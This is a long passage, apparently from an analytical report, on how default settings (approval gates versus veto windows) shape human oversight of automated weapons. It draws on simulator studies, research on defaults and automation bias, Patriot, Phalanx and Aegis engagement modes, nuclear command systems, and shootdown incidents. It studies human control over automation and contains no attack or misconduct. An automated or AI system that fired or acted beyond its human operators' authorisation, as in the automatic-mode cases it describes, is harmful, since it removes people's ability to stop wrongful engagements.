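The more serious problem is that the default hardly ever took effect. No student let the countdown run out more than once, so the computer acted without an answer on at most 24 of 360 images, or under 7%. Students took less than four seconds to judge an image, and the countdown lasted fifteen. In the terms of the cost model, *N* was close to zero, so the experiment found only that people answer equally well under either arrangement when they nearly always answer.

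An earlier experiment by Wasson used the same mission and may show what happens when people rely on the countdown more. According to Reynolds, Wasson's participants handled 89% of the images correctly under consent and 88% under exception, but took 4.6 seconds per image under consent and 6.0 under exception. If about 13% of the images had run to the full fifteen seconds, that alone would explain the longer average. Because the software was 80% accurate, it would also have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, which matches the gap Wasson found. With differences this small, the match could be a coincidence.

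Reynolds thinks money may explain why his students were faster. He offered $100 to the best performer, and Wasson offered $20. If he is right, the share of cases people leave to the default depends partly on what they stand to gain by answering, so it is hard to apply a laboratory value of *N* to a warship.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ most in how much time people had for the work. The ratio of time available to time needed, as defined in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is about four for the Embry-Riddle images and about one half for the collision warnings if the pilot edits the route by hand. The default therefore had few cases to settle in the image task and would have many more in the collision-warning task.

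Workload has a similar effect. In the MIT experiment, the level of automation made no significant difference to scores in the quieter session, and differences appeared only when changes of plan came in quick succession. Pilots seem to expect this. Reynolds cites a 1998 survey in which Olson and Sarter found that airline pilots generally preferred consent but shifted towards exception when workload was high, the task was complex or time was short.

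The reliability of the automation also varied. At Embry-Riddle the software was wrong about one image in five, so the students had good reason to inspect every image, and they corrected roughly three quarters of its errors. At MIT the computer fired correctly unless somebody had cancelled the target, which happened only two or three times in a session. When leaving the automation alone is right almost all of the time, an average score may look good even if operators miss most of the rare cases in which they should intervene.

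The scores depend on how heavily the experimenters penalized wrong actions. Mitchell and colleagues combined the value of the targets destroyed with penalties for mistakes, including strikes on cancelled targets. The penalties correspond to *F* in the cost model and the lost points to *M*, so a heavier penalty for wrongful strikes could have changed which group scored highest. Cummings and Mitchell similarly think that management by exception may be unacceptable for releasing weapons, even though it raises overall performance, and more suitable for missions such as reconnaissance.

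The result of Ruff and colleagues is harder to explain. Cummings and Mitchell object that the 2002 experiment applied one level of automation to the whole job, from navigation to the use of sensors and weapons, so nobody can tell which step benefited from consent. Accounts of a 2004 follow-up by Ruff's group also conflict. Cummings and Mitchell report that it found no difference between consent and exception, whereas Reynolds reports that exception led to higher workload and poorer performance. Either way, the evidence for consent from these simulators comes from one research group, and the evidence for exception comes from comparisons without an approval gate.

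### When people approve the wrong plan

An approval gate protects against a bad proposal only if the person notices that it is bad. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. The pilots flew eight simulated descents in which the flight computer proposed goals and actions that needed their consent. The study varied the type of conflict built into the scenario, the time pressure and the display design.

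Pilots often consented to actions without noticing that they conflicted with what the pilots were trying to do, especially when short of time. This happened even though they were professionals on a familiar aircraft and the system always waited for their consent. To spot a conflict, a pilot has to work out what the computer will do over the next several minutes and compare that with the clearance from air traffic control. A proposal may show the next action clearly but leave the pilot to infer the later consequences.

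A veto window would not have helped a pilot who saw nothing wrong with the plan, but the display could help by showing the consequences before the pilot consents.

### Why people let a default stand

Psychologists and economists have studied defaults mostly in forms, contracts and benefit schemes. They give several reasons why people leave a default in place, and each has a counterpart for an operator at a console.

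The simplest explanation is effort. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation rose sharply, and many of the new members kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked. Leaving the plan took a little work, and people put it off. At a console, answering may take one click or several steps, and the NASA pilots complied more often when it took one click. A designer who wants people to veto bad proposals should therefore make vetoing as easy as approving.

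People may also read a default as advice. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. 42% chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. Changing the answer took almost no effort, so effort alone is a weak explanation for the difference. Some respondents probably took the default as a sign of what the authorities recommended or what most people do.

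A sailor might see the same suggestion in a countdown to launch, reasoning that the navy would not have set the system to fire when no one objects unless firing was usually right. That reasoning may be sound on average, but it is dangerous in the unusual cases that the sailor is there to catch.

In the MIT experiment, the computer highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded and suggested moving a target's deadline. Operators who received these suggestions asked for the most delays, and in the busier session they had the lowest scores. They spent their time trying to prevent problems that might arise in fifteen minutes while their aircraft needed immediate attention.

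Loss of vigilance affects the veto window most directly, because the person's job is to watch for something that seldom happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had observers watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. The sessions at MIT and NASA lasted 30 and 45 minutes and were full of events, so they probably understate how much attention would fade during a quiet night watch at sea.

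Mitchell and colleagues gave the veto group the highest rating for awareness of the current situation, but this is weak evidence that the vetoers were alert. Half of the rating depended on how long aircraft waited at their targets because the operator had lost track of them, and automatic firing shortens that wait whether or not anyone is paying attention.

The last reason is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from a failure to act. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. Many people judged the recommendation worse, although the player's intention was the same in both versions.

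Omission bias could increase the effect of a default on an officer who is torn. At an approval gate, she may hesitate because she fears being responsible for shooting down an airliner, so nothing launches. In a veto window, the fear of being responsible for letting a missile hit the ship may make her hesitate too, but the interceptor then launches.

Some of the Embry-Riddle students told Reynolds that they would not risk targeting a friendly vehicle even when they had very little doubt. They were playing a game for a cash prize, and their reluctance would probably be stronger with real weapons. But it could come either from omission bias or from a reasonable view that hitting a friendly vehicle is much worse than missing an enemy, which would put *F* far above *M*.

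### From pension forms to consoles

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 58 studies. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a substantial effect by the standards of the field. The effect varied widely between studies and was larger where people saw the default as an endorsement or as the existing state of affairs.

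An average of published studies will be too high if journals tend to reject experiments that find nothing. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a different, broader meta-analysis of "nudges", which are changes in how choices are presented and include defaults. Correcting for missing studies reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to about 0.04. This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of any average, but it doesn't refute the evidence on defaults, which is among the stronger parts of that literature.

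Even an accurate average for pensions would be a poor guide to weapons. Much of a pension default's power comes from employees putting off the decision for months, which an officer with twelve seconds cannot do. The employee also chooses according to her own preferences, often knowing little about the subject, while the officer has trained for the decision, which depends on whether the object is in fact a missile. Organ donation differs in another way, since the survey recorded what people said they would agree to in an imagined situation, and even agreement on a real form does not guarantee a transplant.

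The Embry-Riddle students almost never used a default that would have done part of their work for them. When answering is a person's job and there is enough time, inertia seems to matter much less than it does for a form that arrives in the post. The tendency to take a default as advice and the reluctance to cause harm by acting don't depend on people putting off a decision, so they are more likely to carry over. The pension and organ-donor studies can't show how strong they would be when a person has twelve seconds to decide.

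### Automation bias with newer AI

Recent research on automation bias in security decisions has mostly examined when people follow a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to take its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

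If the same pattern holds among military operators, a short introductory course on AI might make them worse at catching its mistakes. But Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public, and people who identify aircraft for a living may behave differently. They also varied who gave the advice but did not test the consequences of not responding.

None of these experiments tests the default itself with a current AI model. To do that, researchers would give trained operators identical proposals from the model and change only what happens when time runs out. The deadline would have to be short enough that people sometimes fail to answer, and the sessions long enough for attention to fade. The proposals would need to include rare, hard-to-spot errors, and researchers would have to record timeouts separately from decisions. The results would provide values for *N*, for *q* in the unanswered cases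 and for the extra errors under each arrangement. The same design would suit the review of long target lists in war or the permission prompts of software agents, where people also face more proposals than they can check carefully.

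## How do commanders set the default through orders and weapon modes?

Researchers set the default in the simulator experiments, but in a military unit, engineers decide which defaults a weapon offers and commanders choose among them through standing orders and switch settings. Commanders often make this choice before anything appears on the radar. Air defence orders are especially explicit because crews may have only seconds to decide whether to fire on aircraft that could be friendly.

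### Weapons free, tight and hold

A *weapons control status* is an order that sets what air-defence units may fire at in a given area and period. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a field manual on air and missile defence, lists three, taken from doctrine shared by all the American services. Under *weapons free*, a unit may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, it may fire only in self-defence or when a higher authority orders it to.

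| May the unit fire? | Friendly | Unidentified | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons tight | No | No | Yes |
| Weapons hold | No | Only on order | Only on order |

The table leaves out self-defence, which every status permits. The column for unidentified aircraft shows the default when an aircraft's identity is in doubt. A commander who moves from weapons tight to weapons free changes only the rule for unidentified aircraft, which units may then fire on. Under weapons hold, units may not fire even on a confirmed enemy until a higher headquarters orders it.

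The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares the weapons control status. It can apply to one type of weapon, one volume of airspace or one kind of aircraft, so a base could be at weapons free for small drones below 300 metres and at weapons tight for everything else.

Weapons tight protects an unidentified aircraft only until a unit declares it hostile. Commanders also issue *hostile criteria*, the conditions under which a unit may make that declaration. One example the U.S. Army gives is an aircraft's failure to send an appropriate friendly identification code. Under that criterion, weapons tight would permit a crew to fire at an airliner with a broken transponder, so the default when identity is in doubt depends on both the weapons control status and the hostile criteria.

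All three statuses permit a unit to fire, but none requires it to. A crew at weapons free can still hold fire when an unknown aircraft is flying slowly along a civil air route.

### When headquarters does not answer

A weapons control status does not specify what happens when someone fails to respond. The U.S. Army uses a separate *mode of control* to settle this between a headquarters and a firing unit. Under centralised control, the unit must ask a higher echelon to authorise each engagement, so it waits if no answer comes. Under decentralised control, the unit engages on its own while the higher echelon monitors it and intervenes only when needed, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two units from firing at the same target.

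A unit that loses every voice, data and chat link switches to what the Army calls autonomous operations. Its commander then takes full responsibility for firing, under the last rules and status received. The doctrine therefore treats losing contact with headquarters differently from waiting for a slow reply. But if the last status was weapons hold, the unit can fire only in self-defence, because no order to fire can reach it.

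Crews that defend against rockets and small drones don't have time to wait for a request to travel up the chain of command, so Army commanders delegate those engagements to the lowest level that the rules allow.

The weapon also has an *engagement mode*, which determines what it does if the operator gives no command. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes the Patriot missile system's console, where the operator selects the weapons control status with one group of buttons and the engagement mode, automatic or semi-automatic, with another. An older U.S. Army manual also lists automatic and manual modes for identification, so a crew can let the software identify aircraft while keeping the decision to fire.

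The status and the engagement mode are separate choices, but the right choice of one depends on the other. Suppose an overwhelmed crew responds to none of 100 tracks (the figures here are invented). The software has identified 60 as hostile, of which 57 are enemies, and has failed to identify the other 40, of which 12 are enemies. A false engagement is four times as bad as a missed one, and in automatic mode the system fires at everything the status permits.

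- In semi-automatic mode, the battery misses all 69 enemies, for a loss of 69.
- In automatic mode at weapons tight, it fires at 3 aircraft it should have spared and misses 12 enemies, for a loss of 24.
- In automatic mode at weapons free, it misses no enemies but fires at 31 aircraft it should have spared, for a loss of 124.

A commander who had good reason to choose automatic mode at weapons tight would have to reconsider that choice before changing the status to weapons free.

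### Patriot

A Patriot crew makes many of its decisions before the first aircraft appears. According to the 1997 manual, the crew enters the battery's location, the terrain that blocks its radar, the areas to search, the priorities, the engagement doctrines and the launch zones. The battalion then approves the start of operations. From that point the computer tracks aircraft and missiles, works out which are hostile and threatening, and ranks them in the order the battery should engage them.

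In semi-automatic mode, the computer presents this ranking and waits for the operator to command an engagement. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) divide the work between a control officer, who decides, and an assistant, who fires. In automatic mode, the computer carries out the engagements unless the operator overrides it.

The operator can override the Patriot's automatic mode in three ways. "Hold fire" stops the engagement and sends a destruct command to any missile in flight towards the target. "Cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold" blocks automatic launches against one chosen target, so the system in effect withholds by default for that target while still acting by default against the rest. Because of the destruct command, the operator can still veto an engagement for a short time after launch, which is an advantage over a gun.

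In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the control logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system designed to defend against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the contractor's engineers. Few harmless objects fly at that height, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly and civil aircraft, where software is much more likely to misidentify objects.

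When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Upgrades then gave the system some ability to hit ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The case for acting by default was strong for these missiles because they arrive too fast for a person to take part in each engagement. Hawley argues that the Army then came to trust the mode far more widely than its record justified.

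He also criticises the mode as nearly all-or-nothing, because operators have few chances to influence the computer's logic as it runs. Crews can create a chance to intervene by putting the launchers on standby, since the computer can't fire from a launcher that isn't ready. But an order to return the launchers to ready then acts as the final approval to fire, even if the person giving it doesn't know that. A misunderstanding of this kind contributed to the loss of a friendly aircraft in 2003.

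### Phalanx and Aegis

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. NAVSEA, the US Navy command that buys and maintains ships, says such weapons are automated because they must respond faster than a person can. In automatic mode, according to a US Navy training manual, the computer selects a threat, engages it and assesses whether the threat has been destroyed. A US Navy description of the automatic sequence also includes a manual override that lets the operator disengage a target. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires.

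ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how an operator might switch to automatic mode only when too many missiles are arriving to handle one at a time. The operator still makes one decision about the attack as a whole, and the program makes the rest.

The Ship Self-Defense System, another shipboard network, offers the same choice over a wider range of responses. It either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires weapons, jams the incoming missile's radar or launches decoys, according to the U.S. Navy's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. Launching a decoy by mistake does far less harm than launching a missile by mistake, so a designer might reasonably let the system launch decoys by default but require approval for missiles.

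Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives the crew more control over the conditions for automatic action. According to a U.S. Navy training text, operators enter *doctrine statements*, which define what the computers will do automatically with targets that meet specific conditions. A statement might cover any track that approaches from a certain direction above a certain speed and below a certain height. According to NAVSEA, in the ordinary sequence radar detects a threat, computers merge the data into a single track, operators select a weapon, and the weapon control system calculates when and where to intercept.

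In *Army of None* (2018), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes Auto-Special, a mode in which the Aegis weapon system fires at tracks that meet the active doctrine statements without waiting for human approval. The crew can disable firing by turning a physical key called the fire inhibit switch.

Unlike a single switch, a doctrine statement sets both defaults. The wording of its conditions determines how the system treats doubtful objects, and the mode determines whether the system then waits for a person. A statement the crew wrote for the open ocean may be badly wrong a day later in a crowded strait, even though the mode has not changed.

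The word "auto" on a panel also doesn't always mean that a weapon can fire on its own. The U.S. Navy's *Weapon Posture 1*, a guide to one of the readiness settings on its ships, lets a commander set the fire-control system to track and engage automatically. According to its notes, the ship still cannot shoot until operators take further steps. Those steps are an approval gate for everything the automatic setting does afterwards.

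### Could the same orders govern autonomous weapons?

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in a 2026 essay for Blaze Media that the armed forces should use weapons control statuses to govern autonomous weapons. He proposed that the permitted status depend on how hard it is to tell targets from bystanders. In a declared war in the Taiwan Strait, where he expects little civilian traffic, a commander could set weapons tight or free. In central Tehran, the same weapon would operate at weapons hold, with a human authorising each engagement.

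The proposal has advantages because commanders already know the terms and a status can vary by place and time. Each status also has a named owner, whereas a confidence threshold deep in a program may have no identifiable owner. Thibeau argues that the public already trusts commanders to set these statuses for human crews, and that the same commanders would be accountable for the results if a machine fired.

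But the statuses don't determine whether a weapon must wait for a person's consent or merely give someone a chance to veto. If a fleet commander puts a group of armed drone boats at weapons tight, the boats may attack ships they have identified as hostile, but either rule could apply. On a Patriot, the engagement mode settles this. Thibeau's scheme would need a similar setting at weapons tight and free, and commanders would have to announce both the status and the setting.

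Weapons hold is also looser than he suggests. It requires an order for most engagements but permits self-defence without one. A human crew understands self-defence as protecting itself and the people nearby. Somebody would have to define it in software for an unmanned boat, and a boat that could fire whenever its software classified something as an attack might do so in a city without human approval. One remedy would be to remove the exception for machines, since losing a drone boat is better than killing the crew of a ferry.

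Under weapons free, a unit may attack anything it has not identified as friendly, including a neutral freighter that its software can't identify. Such cases would be rarer if civilian traffic were minimal, as Thibeau assumes, but the Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime, and some civilian ships would probably still be there when the fighting began.

Thibeau's comparison with human crews is weakest on the difference between permission and instruction. A soldier at "weapons free" may fire but can decide not to. A program that attacks every target meeting its conditions treats that permission as an instruction, unless its designers have given it other reasons to hold back. Thibeau relies on the past record of the looser statuses to support the new weapon, but human judgment made those statuses tolerable, and the new weapon removes it.

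Commanders also can't fix a weapon's design with an order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack are design problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely set by the time a weapon is in service. The group wants certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's history supports this view because crews could choose automatic mode but could not add the intermediate controls that its designers had left out. Similarly, a weapons tight order can't work as intended if the weapon can't reliably recognise a hostile ship.

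The two proposals are compatible because certification could establish which statuses a given weapon can carry out and in what surroundings, and commanders could then choose among those. Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that current US policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop, so an order that named both the status and the engagement mode would fill a gap.

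### Command by negation

Navies have long let human subordinates act by default. In the US Navy's doctrine of *command by negation*, a senior officer delegates air defence, anti-submarine warfare and other tasks to subordinate commanders, who act on their own initiative and report what they are doing. The senior officer intervenes only to overrule them. This suits a fleet under missile attack, when asking for permission could take longer than the attack, and one that is keeping radio silence.

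Sailors use the abbreviation UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed", in messages that state what they will do if no one objects. An air-defence commander might report at noon that she will move two destroyers north at two o'clock unless otherwise directed. If the admiral says nothing, the ships move, as with any veto window.

An autonomous weapon differs from a subordinate of this kind, because the admiral relies on what he knows about the person. He has probably watched her in exercises, including some that went wrong. She has had years of the same training as he has, and can often tell when events no longer fit the plan he approved. She can then ask him before she acts, and she decides what is important enough to report while he still has time to object.

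Designers have to build each of these abilities into software. Hawley calls programs "brittle" if they handle clear cases well but ambiguous ones unreliably, and a brittle program may give no sign that it has met a case it can't handle. The person watching an automatic launcher may also have only a few seconds to stop it, while the admiral had two hours to stop the destroyers.

People tire and panic, and engineers can test a program in many more trials than any officer will ever face. These advantages should count heavily for some tasks. Hawley himself supports near-autonomous operation against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, and warns that an operator who trusts the system too little can hold it back when it should be operating freely.

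He argues that trust has to come from experience with a particular system in a particular kind of situation. A system's record against ballistic missiles is weak evidence of how it will handle aircraft, and a software update may change the behaviour that operators had come to trust. He reports that tests of Patriot upgrades continued to produce serious errors, particularly when events departed from the test script. An officer's judgment also changes, but usually gradually over a career, whereas an update can change the system on every ship overnight.

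The supervisor of an automated system needs experience of the work it does, just as an admiral who oversees an air-defence commander has usually done similar work. Hawley found that Patriot operators did not stay in their jobs long enough to become truly proficient, and concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The crew can still override the system but does not know enough to judge when it should.

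### Nuclear weapons

The choice of default is most extreme for nuclear forces. Commanders want the weapons always to work when a legitimate order arrives and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). In the cost model, *F* and *M* are both enormous, and nobody has the data to estimate *q*.

The United States chose to withhold by default with its bombers. From the late 1950s, the Strategic Air Command used a procedure it first called "fail safe" and later *positive control*. (Air-defence manuals use the same term for tracking and identifying aircraft electronically.) On warning of an attack, bombers could take off and fly towards their targets up to a set point outside enemy territory. The crews turned back unless they received and authenticated a coded order to continue.

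The procedure made it safer to react to a doubtful warning. If the warning was false, the bombers had wasted fuel and perhaps alarmed the other side, but a broken radio or a distracted general would not cause an attack. A ballistic missile, by contrast, cannot be called back, so approval has to come before launch.

Withholding by default also created a weakness. An enemy who destroyed the American headquarters before it sent the order would have turned the bombers around. The Strategic Air Command kept the default but made the order harder to prevent by keeping an airborne command post, known as Looking Glass, continuously in flight from 1961 to 1990.

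The Soviet Union worried about the same attack on its leaders and built a system called Perimeter. Its basic design is well established. If the normal communication links failed, rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear forces. In a test in November 1984, the signal from one of these rockets launched an intercontinental missile, and the system entered service soon afterwards. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

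Accounts differ on how much of the system ran without people. The fullest comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it and was a source for David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). In his account, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then checked whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions and whether it had lost contact with the high command. If both were true, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who would launch the command rockets.

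Other former officials gave American interviewers different accounts in the early 1990s. Some said sensors alone could trigger the launch, while others recalled that military leaders had considered such a design and rejected it. Even if Yarynich's account is correct, it is unclear how much freedom the officers in the bunker had to refuse.

Perimeter's classification depends on which account is right. If Yarynich is right, silence from Moscow transferred authority automatically, but launch still required the people in the bunker to act. The system therefore acted by default when transferring authority but withheld by default at launch. If the accounts of full automation are right, it acted by default all the way to launch.

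Yarynich thought that Perimeter could make a hasty decision less likely. Leaders who feared that the first strike would kill them might otherwise launch on an uncertain warning. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, knowing that retaliation remained possible after their deaths. The argument depends on sensors that work during a nuclear attack and never mistake another event for one. A secret system also gives the other side no reason for restraint, and Perimeter was secret for years.

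The United States and China have since made public commitments to human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress added that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. When they met in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this.

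The joint statement is narrower than the American one because it covers the decision but not the information a leader would base it on. A president who ordered a launch after software wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have made the decision. The statement also doesn't specify which human must be in control, or what should happen if that person can't answer. Even Perimeter would arguably comply, since by Yarynich's account an officer in a bunker would make the final choice.

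## What has each setting cost in air and missile defence?

Air-defence crews have both fired on the wrong targets and failed to fire on real threats. Official investigators have reconstructed several of these errors almost minute by minute, whereas nobody knows how often a nuclear default would go wrong. The best-documented cases are American. In 1987 the frigate Stark was hit by two missiles without firing a shot, in 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft.

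### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and it was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

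The Tornado sent no identification reply because of a fault in its transponder, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The software counted a missing reply towards a hostile classification. Its other criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The system therefore treated the Tornado as hostile when its identity was in doubt. A stricter weapons control status would not have protected it from a launch in self-defence.

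Accounts differ on how automatic the launch was. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, and Caplin (2004), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which sounds as if it fired by itself, but in the inquiry "autonomous" means that the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

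However, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", and Hawley blames both of the year's shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Neither source gives this battery's setting. The British account's phrase "decide whether to engage" suggests that somebody chose to fire, but it could also describe a crew with one minute to override an automatic launch.

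If the crew approved the launch, the default had no effect. If they let an automatic launch run, a default to withhold would have saved the Tornado only if they had then refused or hesitated to approve the launch. That seems doubtful, because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found the crew fully trained, although The Register (2004) mentioned inexperienced troops. The problem was that the crew's training had covered generic threats but not false alarms.

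Waiting would probably have worked. The board thought the software would have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed. The simple cost model left out this benefit of delay, and an approval gate provides it only if the person approving is willing to wait for part of the minute.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

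On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

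This is the clearest case of harm from a default to act. Headquarters did not yet intend to fire at the supposed missile, and nobody decided to shoot at the aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers, and the battery would have waited for a command to engage. The crew might still have given that command, since the screen showed a ballistic missile and they had learned to believe the screen, but whoever gave it would have known that it meant firing.

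An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this judgement relied on hindsight. The destruct command still allowed a veto, but only if somebody realised within moments that the system was wrong. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

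### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Navy (2018) released Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation with his opinions removed. It contains a detailed timeline.

The crew knew about the aircraft well before it attacked. At about 20:15 the captain told the tactical action officer, who directed the ship's defences in his absence, to watch it closely. At 21:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked permission to warn it by radio, and the officer told him to wait. At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship. Nobody in the combat information centre noticed for about two minutes, and by then the pilot was firing his first missile. It struck at about 21:09, and the second followed within 30 seconds.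 The crew therefore had about four minutes to respond after the turn, but only about two after the first launch.

Captain Glenn Brindel said afterwards that he normally kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He was in effect treating a mistaken engagement as worse than a failure to engage a real threat.

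Sharp found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack, not in manual. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew placed it in stand-by at about 21:08. The two accounts disagree about the earlier setting, but in both the gun was in stand-by when the missiles arrived. Even manual mode would have depended on the operator, and a recommendation might have appeared on an unattended console. The operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the officer in charge, and a colleague did not send anyone to fetch him until 21:04.

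So the Stark comes close to a pure no-answer case, and automatic mode could have mattered a great deal. But the Phalanx gun might not have hit the missiles. On frigates of this class it sits near the stern, behind the superstructure. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The Stark's gun also had a badly connected wire in its elevation circuitry, and the crew had not fired it for calibration since March.

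Sharp blamed the people in command more than the setting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, he concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". That system included the ship's missiles and decoys as well as the gun. The rules of engagement had not prevented the crew from defending the ship either, since they included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

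There may also have been a better setting than the one Brindel described. He said he chose manual mode, which kept the gun from firing if nobody responded, because he worried about doubtful objects. But an unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* claimed that a crew could program the Phalanx, in any mode, to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. If that is right, Brindel could have protected slow aircraft by narrowing what counted as a target, and still have let the gun fire if nobody responded.

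### USS Vincennes

The Navy modified its rules of engagement after the attack. It also reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Other captains in the Gulf could conclude from this that waiting too long might end their careers.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew identified the Airbus as an F-14 fighter, although it was transmitting a civil identification code. Several sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's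 investigation, said Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

The approval gate worked as its designers intended, since nothing launched until the captain consented. Fogarty concluded that the Aegis combat system had also worked as designed, and that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led the crew to misread correct data. The design made misreading easier because the large screens did not display altitude next to the track. A sailor had to read successive numbers from a smaller display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing.

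Because Rogers answered, the default on silence had no effect. What Aegis would have done in its automatic mode is less clear, because it depends on the doctrine statement. A statement that required a descending track would not have matched the airliner, and the passengers would have lived. A statement that relied on the crew's identification of the aircraft as hostile might have fired sooner than Rogers did. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, so the same kind of gate could have produced the opposite result with a different person deciding.

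### When the operator fires without an answer

Rules can set a default to withhold fire that the machine does not enforce. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

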